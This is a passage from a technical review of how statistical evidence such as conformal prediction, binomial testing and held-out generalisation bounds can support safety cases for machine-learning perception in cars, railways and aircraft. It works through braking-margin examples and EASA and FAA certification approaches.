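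Littlewood and Strigini replied in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022) that if the date affects the program, a proper test samples the dates on which it will run, so leaving out leap days is a textbook mistake in using the method. The binomial calculation assumes independent trials and a constant failure probability. These assumptions do not always hold, but they are plausible for a reactor protection system that may act once a year. The software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant had a target failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, which engineers eventually demonstrated by statistical testing. Bishop confirms in *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020) that the British nuclear industry uses such testing for safety-critical systems.

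Ladkin (2022) sets out the conditions more exactly in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*. Engineers must define a trial with a known starting state and a clear outcome, and earlier trials must not affect later ones. Resetting the memory before each trial removes the counter problem. A network that processes each image separately easily meets the condition that trials be independent, because it keeps no data from earlier images. Software that tracks a pedestrian from frame to frame does keep such data, so the trial should be a whole encounter that starts with an empty tracker. Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should simply look up a number of hours in IEC 61508 and claim the safety integrity level listed beside it.

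Tudor (2015) accepted in the same mailing-list thread that the environment is almost certainly random, and denied only that this gives the software a reliability. But if random inputs sometimes trigger a fixed fault, a deterministic program will still fail at some rate. Butler and Finelli accepted this, although they thought very low rates were impossible to measure. The rate depends on both the program and its environment, so it can change when either does.

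The case for using an error rate is stronger for learned components. A network that estimates distance and errs on one image in a million is much safer than one that errs on one in ten, but both would fail a test that required perfection. Salay and colleagues doubt that more training data can make errors rare enough at the higher ASILs, and recommend measures such as adding a second pedestrian recogniser with a different model and training set.

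Daniels and Tudor are right, though, that a measured rate cannot replace an integrity level. Passing every test does not show that anyone reviewed the requirements or controlled changes to the code, nor can a product's failure rate be inferred from a record of careful development. The third edition of IEC 61508 reflects part of this distinction by clarifying, according to Genorma, the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component has achieved.

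*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. For the braking car, the engineers would cite the 3.4-metre bound under a claim about how often the network fails, and their records of data collection, training and review under a separate claim about how they built it. If the target is the SIL 3 hourly rate, the first claim falls short by a factor of 40,000, however carefully the engineers developed the network.

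## From one component's coverage to hazards of the whole system

The braking car's 3.4-metre margin may fail in at most one encounter in 1,000, but that is not a collision rate, because some failures are harmless and the car can hit someone even when the margin holds. If a pedestrian crosses 60 metres ahead and reaches the pavement long before the car arrives, a distance estimate that is 5 metres too long causes no harm. In another encounter, the car might be travelling at 50 km/h with an exact distance estimate, and the margin makes it brake 3.4 metres earlier than it would need to on a dry road. If the road is wet and the car decelerates at only 5 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², it still hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

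The coverage figure can also leave out pedestrians the network never detects, because they have no distance estimate to apply a margin to.

### Signals the detector never finds

In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) studied networks that draw a box around each light signal in images taken from the front of a train. They collected 1,395 images from videos of 25 French railway lines and marked 2,382 signals by hand. Only 10.6 per cent of the best network's boxes contained the whole signal. The researchers used 700 calibration images to calculate how far to extend each side of a box, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. On 395 test images, coverage rose to 92.1 per cent when they enlarged every box by the same number of pixels, and to 89.4 per cent when they enlarged each in proportion to its size.

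Those percentages include only the signals that the network detected. If a network detected 60 per cent of the signals on a line and its widened boxes fully covered 90 per cent of those, the boxes would fully cover 54 per cent of all the signals on the line.

A larger follow-up, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), used 3,414 images from 41 videos to compare two guarantees, each allowing a 10 per cent error rate. One covers only detected signals. The other uses conformal risk control and counts every signal in the image, so an undetected signal adds to the loss. The table shows roughly how many times longer the sides of the boxes had to be.

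| Network | Only detected signals count | Every signal counts |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, as supplied | 1.35 | Target unattainable |
| DETR, as supplied | 1.81 | Target unattainable |
| DiffusionDet, as supplied | 1.53 | 3.22 |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on railway images | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, retrained on railway images | 1.61 | 3.36 |

YOLOv5m looks best in the first column because it predicted few boxes and placed them accurately. In the second column, its retrained version is the worst of the three that reached the target, because its boxes had to be widened enough to also cover signals it had missed. Two networks could not reach the target at any box size, because widening boxes does not help in an image where the network predicted none.

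Even the second column may be too favourable, because the researchers chose the images by running a detector over the videos at a very sensitive setting. A signal that this detector missed is in the data only if the detector responded to something else in the same frame. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to bring the risk low enough for certified use.

The braking car's engineers can include undetected pedestrians by scoring each one as an infinite overestimate. One such case among the 4,999 calibration encounters would raise the margin from 3.4 to 4.3 metres, and a second would make it infinite.

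### From misses to collisions

Suppose that on a quiet route the car meets one pedestrian an hour. One encounter in 100 is critical, meaning that the car must brake at once to avoid a collision. One critical miss in ten ends in a collision, where a miss is an encounter in which the margin fails. The rate of collisions caused by misses is then

encounters per hour × share that are critical × miss rate in critical encounters × share of critical misses that end in a collision.

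The coverage guarantee limits the miss rate over all encounters, but the formula requires the miss rate in critical encounters. In each row of the table, the overall miscoverage is 0.001.

| How the misses fall | Miss rate, critical encounters | Miss rate, other encounters | Collisions from misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.001 | 0.001 | One per million hours |
| Ten times as often in critical encounters | 0.0092 | 0.0009 | One per 109,000 hours |
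| Only in critical encounters | 0.1 | 0 | One per 10,000 hours |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 100 because of one sub-claim, that the margin fails no more often in critical encounters than in encounters overall. A safety case that derives a collision rate directly from coverage depends on this sub-claim implicitly. The sub-claim is doubtful because a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vans is both more likely to require immediate braking and harder for a camera to see.

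Testing the sub-claim would take a lot of driving. A fresh sample of 5,000 encounters would contain about 50 critical ones. If the margin held in all 50, the 95 per cent upper bound on the critical miss rate would still be 5.8 per cent, which allows one collision per 17,000 hours. To bring the bound down to 0.1 per cent, the engineers would need 2,995 critical encounters without a miss. Collecting that many at their natural frequency would take about 300,000 hours of driving. The engineers could stage critical encounters with dummies on a test track, but they would have to argue that the dummies are as hard to detect as real pedestrians.

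### How errors combine

A collision can have several causes, and the simplest way to combine their probabilities is the union bound. The chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances, however the failures depend on one another. If the distance estimate fails in 0.001 of encounters, detection in 0.0005 and the brakes in 0.0001, at least one of them fails in at most 0.0016 of encounters. Over long periods the bound becomes useless. With a miss rate of 0.001, the bound on the probability of at least one miss in 1,000 encounters is 1, whereas the probability would be 63 per cent if the encounters were independent.

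The union bound can also make a system more cautious than it needs to be. The first railway study divided the 10 per cent error allowance equally among the four sides of a box. The second also tried calibrating the largest of the four errors as a single score. For DiffusionDet, this reduced the factor by which the sides were lengthened from 1.88 to 1.53, and coverage fell from 96 to 92 per cent, closer to the target of 90. Where engineers can measure a combined error directly, calibrating it gives a less cautious bound than adding up separate allowances.

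Errors in successive frames are harder to combine. Suppose the car stops in time if any one of three frames gives a good distance estimate, and each frame fails with probability 0.001. All three fail together once in a billion encounters if the failures are independent, and once in 1,000 if they always coincide. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the true figure is probably much closer to one in 1,000. Without data on whole encounters, the engineers can defend only the second of these figures.

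Redundant sensors raise the same problem. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Assuming the sensors fail independently, the paper estimates that the combined system fails in 1.1 encounters per 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many.

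That saving depends on the sensors failing separately. If dense spray blinds two of them together in one encounter in 5,000, the failure rate is about 21 per 100,000, nearly twenty times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have an 82 per cent chance of containing no such event. Werling and colleagues therefore model shared causes explicitly. They keep any factor that affects several sensors, even if its effect on each is weak. One of their examples is rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance.

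Finding these factors takes well-designed experiments. In another example, with simulated data, engineers test four factors that might affect a sensor's detection distance. When they change one factor at a time over 100 trials, they miss the effect of the other vehicle's angle because it disappears at low speed. They find it in 96 trials when they test all 16 combinations of high and low values.

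The component that uses the estimates can also make errors more common. Suppose a planner compares ten routes through a crowd and picks the one where the nearest pedestrian seems farthest away. If each distance has a 0.001 chance of being badly overestimated, and an overestimate makes a route look best, the chance that the chosen route has one is close to 0.01. The network's error rate is still 0.001 per estimate, but the planner favors routes with overestimated distances.

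### From component conditions to a system target

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, deal with unknown dependence by working out the worst and best plausible cases. Their car drives along a straight road at a constant speed and brakes when its estimated distance to an object falls below a threshold. The threshold is longer than the braking distance, so the car receives several estimates while there is still time to stop. It hits the object only if all of them are too long.

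In the worst case, all the errors coincide, and the chance of a collision with an object is the failure rate of the best frame. A component that is good enough in this case is good enough whatever the dependence between errors. For example, if there is less than one object per 100 km and the chosen frame fails with probability below 0.001, the car has fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 collisions per kilometre, or one per 100,000 km. Either of these two statistical limits could be false, and by the union bound, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their error levels.

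Overestimates in neighbouring frames are likely to occur together, so the best plausible case is that errors are independent. If the car would miss the target even then, it is unsafe. If three frames each fail one time in ten, the collision chance per object is at least 0.001, so a car that encounters one object per 100 km would average at least one collision per 100,000 km. If the car meets the target in the best case but not in the worst, the bounds don't show whether it is safe. The range between the two cases can be wide. If three frames each fail one time in 1,000, the collision rate could be anywhere from one per billion objects to one per 1,000.

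Bounding the two rates separately takes much less driving than testing the collision rate directly. Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider a target of at most one collision per million kilometres, with 90 per cent confidence. They split it into at most one object per 1,000 km and a failure probability of at most 0.001 per object. If both true values are half those limits, 15,922 perception tests and 26,498 km of road survey each have an 80 per cent chance of giving the required result. Direct testing would take at least 2.3 million km without a collision.

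The perception tests must use objects like those on the road. The example also treats needless braking as harmless and leaves out brake faults. The paper presents the example as an illustration and does not claim it is realistic.

A real vehicle has more components and more hazards, so its safety case needs a longer linking argument that traces each hazard to specific component errors. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues) builds one from two established techniques. In a hazard and operability study, experts go through the system's functions with prompts such as "too much" and "too little" to find dangerous deviations. Engineers then turn the results into fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of component failures cause a given accident. They set a tolerable probability for the accident and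 work down the tree to find how often each component can be allowed to fail.

To check whether a classifier meets its share, Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

failure probability = sum over all cells of (how often inputs fall in the cell × how often the network errs there).

This is a more detailed version of the braking calculation, which had only two cells, one for critical encounters and one for all others. The engineers can also count only dangerous errors, such as mistaking a red light for green. In a demonstration with two-dimensional data, the method uses 62,500 cells. Images would need far too many cells, so the method compresses them to their main features and examines a sample of cells.

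The method depends on seven stated assumptions, including that the data reflect actual use and that the estimates for different cells are independent. The weakest assumption is that the network does better than guessing in every cell. The method relies on this to treat the network's majority answer as the correct label in cells with no labelled data. If the network is consistently wrong in such a cell, the method will record it as almost perfectly reliable there. This is most likely to happen with unfamiliar inputs, so an assessor should ask how much of the car's use falls in cells without labels.

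### Guarantees for dangerous situations

A guarantee can also apply directly to the dangerous cases. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) calibrates a warning system so that it misses at most a chosen share of the situations that would become unsafe without action. The method takes only the unsafe cases from the calibration data and records the safety score a prediction model gave each one. The system then issues an alert unless a new situation scores as safer than nearly all of them. This is group-wise calibration with a single group, the unsafe situations.

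A 5 per cent limit on missed alerts requires at least 20 unsafe examples, and about 30 to keep false alarms reasonably low. The researchers tested the method on two sets of driving data, using 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration in the first and about 50 in the second. Missed alerts stayed within the theoretical limit in both, and well under 1 per cent of safe situations in the first triggered an alert. For a robot that picks up objects, a 5 per cent limit gave 5 per cent missed alerts and 11 per cent false alarms. When the researchers replaced the safety prediction with random numbers, the limit still held, but the system raised an alert in at least 90 per cent of safe cases.

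Engineers may collect extra dangerous cases, because the share of safe ones does not affect the guarantee. The dangerous cases must still resemble those the system meets in service. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. A system that misses exactly 5 per cent of dangerous situations has a 21 per cent chance of catching 30 out of 30, so 30 examples cannot show with high confidence that one particular system meets the limit.

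Luo and colleagues point out that the guarantee means more to a driver, who may face one such emergency in a lifetime, than to a company with a large fleet, whose cars may all fail together. They argue that this is not a serious problem in practice, because the missed-alert rate varied little over 100 random splits of the driving data. This evidence is weak. At a 2 per cent limit, the reported variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points, more than the limit itself. The experiment also used one trajectory from each scene and shuffled them, so it could not show the effect of a shared cause, such as a snowstorm that affects hundreds of cars on the same day.

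In the braking example, a system that misses 5 per cent of critical encounters would have one collision per 20,000 hours. Getting to one per million hours requires limiting misses to 0.1 per cent, which takes about 1,000 critical examples. Collecting these would take about 100,000 hours of driving, at one critical encounter per 100 hours.

### Calibrating on whole runs

A further problem with guarantees for single moments is that when the system acts on them, its actions change what it meets next. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, studied this with a simulated car overtaking another on a two-way road. The car's ordinary controller ignores other traffic, and 23 of its 50 runs ended in a collision or off the road. A safety filter predicts the margin by which the car would avoid failure if a learned backup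 policy took over, and switches to that policy when the predicted margin is too small. The researchers used conformal prediction on 10,000 simulated states to decide how much to subtract from each prediction to allow for error.

The subtraction made the filter switch earlier, so the car met states that were rare in the calibration data. The researchers acknowledge that exchangeability may then fail. With the error rate set at 6 per cent, five separately trained filters had between 1 and 11 failures in 50 runs. The filter with 11 failures had the largest safety margin. The researchers think it handed over control too early, in situations its backup policy had not learned to handle. A combination of the five filters, which used the most confident one at each step, had 2 failures.

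The second stage of their method treats a whole run as one data point, which avoids the problem. They fix the complete system, start it from randomly drawn conditions and count the runs in which it ever fails. For N runs with k failures, they give the probability of a safe run a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. Their proof sets the conformal error level from the observed number of failures, although the ordinary theorem requires that level to be fixed in advance. The 95 per cent limit is still sound because it is identical to the exact binomial bound. Two failures in 50 runs give an upper limit of 12 per cent on the failure rate.

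Errors within a run can depend on one another in any way, because the count already includes their combined effect. But a run with hundreds of time steps provides only one data point. The bound applies only to the simulator, so using it for a real road requires evidence that simulated and real runs fail equally often.

### Safety as a property of the system

Some safety engineers would reject any attempt to argue for a system's safety from its components. If safety is a property of the whole system, the system can cause harm even when every part meets its requirement. A car may detect a pedestrian correctly and brake as designed, and a lorry may still hit it from behind. Neither the camera nor the brakes failed, so a bound on the failure rate of either would not cover the accident. Paterson and colleagues similarly hold that a component is safe only in relation to its system.

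Calibration at system level answers this objection, since whole runs include interactions that nobody thought to list, but it needs a lot of data. Werling and colleagues use the term "Approval Trap" for building a car first and then trying to measure its failure rate by driving, which would take a large fleet many years. They propose measuring the components and their shared causes instead, then simulating the whole car many times with those uncertainties included. This covers interactions between the factors in the model but misses any that nobody has modelled, so the objection still applies to component bounds used alone.

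System tests can still check the component argument with far less driving than it would take to measure the collision rate. If every miss fell on a critical encounter, the braking car would have a critical miss about once in 1,000 hours, and only a 5 per cent chance of driving 3,000 hours without one. A 3,000-hour test with no critical misses would therefore be good evidence against the worst row of the collision table, but little evidence against the middle row, where critical misses come about once in 11,000 hours. The engineers would also need a second, more accurate distance sensor on the test cars, because the camera's own records do not show critical misses that don't end in a collision.

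## Generalisation guarantees in aviation certification

A network usually makes more errors on new inputs than on the data its developers used to build it. The difference is the generalisation gap, and a generalisation guarantee is an upper limit on that gap that holds with a stated confidence. Developers can add this limit to the error rate on their own data to bound the error rate in flight, if that data is a fair sample of flight conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has called such guarantees the main challenge in approving machine learning, as Aviation Today (2021) reported.

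### Training data or test data

The simplest guarantee in learning theory extends Hoeffding's inequality from one model to many. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ error on the data + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where n is the number of independent cases and M is the number of models the developers could have ended up with after seeing the data. Training picks a model because it does well on the training data, so the bound has to hold for every model that training could have produced. The Bonferroni correction achieves this, at the cost of the extra term ln M.

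The ln M term is very large for a neural network. Even a small network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, trained a network to find runways in camera images, using 23,442 real images. With that many images, the formula limits the gap for the million-parameter network to almost 22. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so this limit would hold for any network, including one that guesses. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images.

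Theorists have tried to tighten such bounds by replacing the number of settings with other measures of complexity, such as the size of the network's weights. In *MLEAP*, a research project that EASA commissioned, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried several bounds on aviation tasks. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. They also warn that some measures based on weight size correlate negatively with generalisation, so these measures can rank networks in the wrong order.

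A held-out test set avoids the problem. If the developers finalise the network before they look at the test data, M is 1, however many parameters the network has. With 3,488 independent test images, the number Durand and colleagues held back, the formula limits the gap to 2.1 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. If developers tested 20 networks on those images and kept the best, M would be 20 and the limit would rise to 2.9 points. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn that developers who evaluate several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantee unless they control the process carefully.

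### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Developers cannot trace learned parameters to requirements as they do lines of code, so EASA asks for learning assurance instead. According to the definition in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), this covers the planned work by which developers show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs, generalises and withstands disturbances well enough.

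Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from system requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software, added a second V for the learning, which makes a W. Cima and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Derive the learned component's requirements from those of the system.
2. Collect and label separate data for training, validation and testing.
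3. Choose the metrics, the candidate networks and the training environment.
4. Train the networks and use the validation data to select one.
5. Evaluate the selected network on the test data, to establish its performance guarantees and find its failure cases.
6. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Check that the converted network keeps the required performance.
8. Check independently that the developers used the data correctly and that the data meet the requirements.
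9. Verify the requirements of the whole system.

EASA attaches numbered objectives to this process, including LM-04, which requires quantifiable generalisation bounds. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers typically address LM-04 by combining extensive testing with theoretical analysis, including complexity measures. Other objectives require test data that are independent and reflect operating conditions, and evidence that the conversion in step 6 has not made the network worse.

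The data must also be representative and must be complete, which means covering every part of the operational domain. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking how much data falls into each. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) shows why the cells matter, using a system that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. The system's requirements call for images from three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, three ranges of distance, three of camera height and three of sideways offset. Four well-chosen images could include every one of these conditions but would cover only four of their 1,296 combinations.

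A declared domain also needs limits. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested asking developers where the domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and borderline conditions. The regulators should also ask how anyone would notice if the data drifted after deployment. According to Cima and colleagues, any guarantee on unseen data requires a check that incoming data fit the expected distribution.

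### What the studies concluded

EASA and Daedalean ran two joint studies. The first, published in March 2020, used a camera-based landing aid as its example. It defined the W-shaped process and worked out how a generalisation guarantee, combined with monitoring and filtering, could enter an aircraft's safety assessment. The second ended in May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft. Cima and colleagues concluded that the two studies together had investigated every step of the W. They also stressed that a guarantee obtained on a development computer must still hold on the aircraft. Their report carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectations about future approvals.

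MLEAP, which finished in May 2024, looked for practical ways to meet the objectives. Airbus Protect and two French partners tested methods on three tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. None of the tools they tested could isolate even some of these factors, so an expert still has to interpret the results. Most robustness properties could be verified only locally, around particular inputs.

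The project recommends supplementing theoretical generalisation bounds with hypothesis tests, simulation and conformal prediction. The theoretical bounds fail for deep networks, which most camera systems use, so the evidence for LM-04 comes mainly from held-out tests. The project's performance targets, a 10 per cent word error rate for speech and 95 per cent accuracy for damage detection, were also modest by aviation standards. Galibert and colleagues point out that developers need to know how the errors in the remaining 5 per cent of cases are distributed.

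### Where the rules stand

Aviation certification sorts functions into design assurance levels. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA initially accepts no machine learning at levels A or B, and it accepts only networks that learn from labelled data before they enter service. Developers may not claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

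EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had still not issued its responses as of 10 September. A second proposal is to apply the general standards to individual parts of aviation, such as aerodromes.

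The technical guidance is more developed than the rules. In June EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.

Industry is writing its own standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through a joint group of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the group planned to release the first version in mid-2026. That version would cover only levels C and D because members could not agree on guidance for A or B. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objected that the draft concentrated on how developers build a model, with too little on evaluating the finished one.

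The FAA has no general rules for machine learning and works case by case. For example, Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is level D because the pilot can ignore the advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA approved a document recording that agreement. For later applications, the FAA expects developers to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model, including its expected error on new data, the statistical confidence in its output, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

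A bound computed on held-out data is useful under both the FAA's and EASA's processes. It is more central to the FAA's, where it directly addresses expected error and confidence. In EASA's process, it supports one of many objectives.

### A runway detector with a failure target

Durand and colleagues went furthest towards a numerical certification argument. They worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, and treated the network as a black box, judging it more by its performance than by its inner workings. Their illustrative hazard analysis classifies failure to detect the runway as level C and allows it at most once in 10,000 approaches. Aviation usually limits major failures to one per 100,000 flight hours, so this target is ten times looser for one-hour flights.

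They estimated the failure rate with a method called Bayesian safety validation. Software simulates an image under chosen conditions and records whether the network finds the runway. It then fits a surrogate, a simple statistical model that predicts where in the domain the network fails, and uses it to choose the next conditions to simulate. The estimated failure probability is the average predicted chance of failure, weighted by how often each condition occurs, as in Dong and colleagues' method for classifiers.

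The demonstration varied only the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, up to four nautical miles. Durand and colleagues deliberately stopped after 33 rounds, with an estimate of 0.0058, to show what developers can do when a network misses its target, as this one did by a factor of 58. Developers could retrain the network for the conditions where it fails, or switch it on only within two nautical miles of the runway, which Durand and colleagues say would meet the target.

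An assessor should be cautious about that last claim because the method gives an estimate without an upper confidence limit. A hundred random simulations with no failure would support an upper bound of only 3 per cent on the failure rate, so an estimate near one in 10,000 from a short run depends mostly on the surrogate's assumption that similar conditions give similar results. As with frames and encounters, the units also differ. The calculation gives a rate per position, while the target is a rate per approach, and each approach takes the aircraft through many positions.

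The 3,488 real test images provide less evidence than the same number of independent images would, because they all come from nine flights. Durand and colleagues did not split images of the same landing between the training and test sets, which prevents leaks but does not make the test images independent of one another. If each flight counts as one case, nine flights without a failure give an upper bound of 28 per cent on the failure rate per flight.

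Direct testing would be feasible for this target, though. Xwing's cargo airline was making more than 400 flights a week, so cameras on every aircraft could have recorded the 29,956 approaches needed in about 17 months.

### Two networks that must agree

Dmitriev and colleagues used a different method to aim for level C. Their earlier level D version of the runway sign classifier only informs the pilot. The level C version can trigger a warning or automatic braking if the aircraft is about to pass a stop sign without permission. It runs two networks side by side, and a monitor blocks the output when they disagree. Aviation practice allows each of two dissimilar components to meet a lower level than the system, so each network needs only level D.

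The designers deliberately made the two networks different. One is a YOLOv2 detector written in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The other is a Faster R-CNN detector written in Python and trained on images from the X-Plane simulator. The requirements also specify different hardware, developers and verifiers. The second network reached 100 per cent average precision on its simulated test images.

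The monitor passes an output if both networks name the same sign and their boxes overlap enough. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the threshold is 0.32. Two boxes of equal size pass when they share just under half their area. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this threshold to keep the output available more than 95 per cent of the time. This choice limits how often the monitor blocks an output, but not how often both networks make the same mistake.

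The case for level C therefore depends on the two networks failing for different reasons. Different code and training images make this more likely, but both simulators may omit the same thing, such as a worn sign or a dirty lens, and finding out would require real images. EASA also might not accept the argument, given its reluctance to lower a network's level on the basis of the system around it.

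### A conformal box around the runway

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, Airbus, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the first stage of a landing system. A detector draws a box around the runway, the software crops the image to that box, and later stages locate the runway's corners and calculate the aircraft's position. If the box cuts off a corner, the calculated position becomes unreliable.

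Ordinary accuracy scores can be high even when the predicted boxes miss part of the runway. Two YOLO detectors scored about 97 and 98 per cent on the usual measure, which is based on overlap, but only about 1 per cent when the researchers also required the box to contain the whole runway. The researchers then used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes, dividing the permitted error rate equally among the four sides. This raised the stricter scores to between 53 and 57 per cent, while the boxes' sides grew by only 11 to 16 per cent on average.

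The coverage target was 70 per cent, and measured coverage ranged from 73.9 to 77.1 per cent. Even the version with the highest coverage cut off part of the runway in about 23 per cent of cases. The study was designed to compare methods and does not specify an assurance level or a failure-rate target. Its test set of 2,315 images is too small to support a strict target. Even if every image were used for calibration, the method could not guarantee a miscoverage rate below about 0.0017 with finite boxes. A target of one in 10,000 would need at least 39,999 calibration images, because the allowed error is split across the box's four sides, which leaves one in 40,000 for each.

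The guarantee also covers only boxes that the researchers could match to a runway, so a runway the detector misses altogether needs a separate bound, as the railway signals did. The test set mixes real and simulated images, and an airline would have to show that this mixture resembles images from its own landing approaches.

### The distance to one in a billion

Durand and colleagues' hazard analysis limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion approaches. The table compares the three cases with that figure. The comparison is rough because the cases measure different events, and a badly placed box would not necessarily cause an accident.

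| Case | Criticality aimed at | Result | Multiple of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durand and colleagues | Level C, at most 1 failure in 10,000 approaches | Estimated failure probability of 0.0058, from a run stopped early | 5.8 million |
| Dmitriev and colleagues | Level C, argued from two dissimilar networks | 100% average precision for one network on simulated images | Not comparable |
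| Zouzou and colleagues | None stated | 23% of boxes cut off part of the runway, at best | 230 million |

Even if the runway detector had met its level C target, it would still have fallen short by a factor of 100,000. As with cars, testing alone cannot close that gap.

Developers hope to make up much of the difference with monitors that reject bad outputs during flight. Durand and colleagues' design checks whether the runway's corners form a plausible shape, whether the estimated position has jumped, and whether that position agrees with satellite navigation and the radio landing system. Such checks can catch many errors, but developers also need evidence of how reliably the monitor works. To reduce undetected failures from one in 10,000 approaches to one in a billion, the monitor would have to catch all but one in 100,000 of the detector's failures. Showing this by testing, with 95 per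 cent confidence, would require the monitor to catch about 300,000 detector failures without missing any. At one failure in 10,000 approaches, collecting them would take about three billion approaches, the same number as testing the whole system directly. Developers could produce the failures in a simulator instead, but they would then have to show that the simulated failures resemble real ones.

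## How doubt about the assumptions changes the bound

The braking car's engineers have 95 per cent statistical confidence that the 3.4-metre margin fails in at most one encounter in 1,000. That figure accounts for an unlucky calibration set, but not for wrong labels or a biased sample. Assurance confidence has to cover all three. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) lists what can lower assurance confidence: weak evidence (including low statistical confidence), gaps in the reasoning, a claim that does not suit the system, and changes that leave a once-valid argument out of date.

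Reviewers usually express doubts about the assumptions in words, but some researchers quantify them, which can change the risk estimate by orders of magnitude.

### When the argument may be wrong

The simplest calculation needs two more numbers besides the bound: the probability that the argument is sound, and the highest plausible failure rate if it is not. The risk is then at most

P(sound) × claimed rate + P(unsound) × worst rate if unsound.

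Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example from work with Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10 per cent have one in a hundred. Someone who boards a new model and knows nothing else about it faces a risk of up to 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in a thousand, which is 10,000 times the certified figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the worse 10 per cent of models, so proving a rate of one in a billion for the others would hardly change the total.

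Milder doubts have a smaller effect. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example in which there is 99 per cent confidence in a claim of one failure in a billion demands, and a worst case of one in 1,000 if the claim is wrong. The overall probability of failure per demand is then about one in 100,000.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008) applied the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. Experts had missed a significant flaw in the safety argument for an earlier collider. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 has a serious error, the risk may depend mainly on what happens when the argument is wrong, which is the hardest part to estimate.

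For the braking car, suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that all the premises behind the bound hold, and thinks the margin could fail in one encounter in ten if they do not. The overall bound on the probability of failure is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0109. Collecting ten times as much data, to tighten the original bound from 0.001 to 0.0001, would reduce the overall bound only to 0.0101.

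A backup claim, which is a more modest claim that holds even if the main one is wrong, helps far more. Suppose track tests with separately measured distances show that the margin fails in at most one encounter in 100, whatever is wrong with the street data. The total then falls to 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0019. Strigini notes that regulators like to see such material, although it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. A backup claim helps mostly in early use, because a long record of safe operation eventually rules out the worst cases anyway.

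### Conservative Bayesian inference

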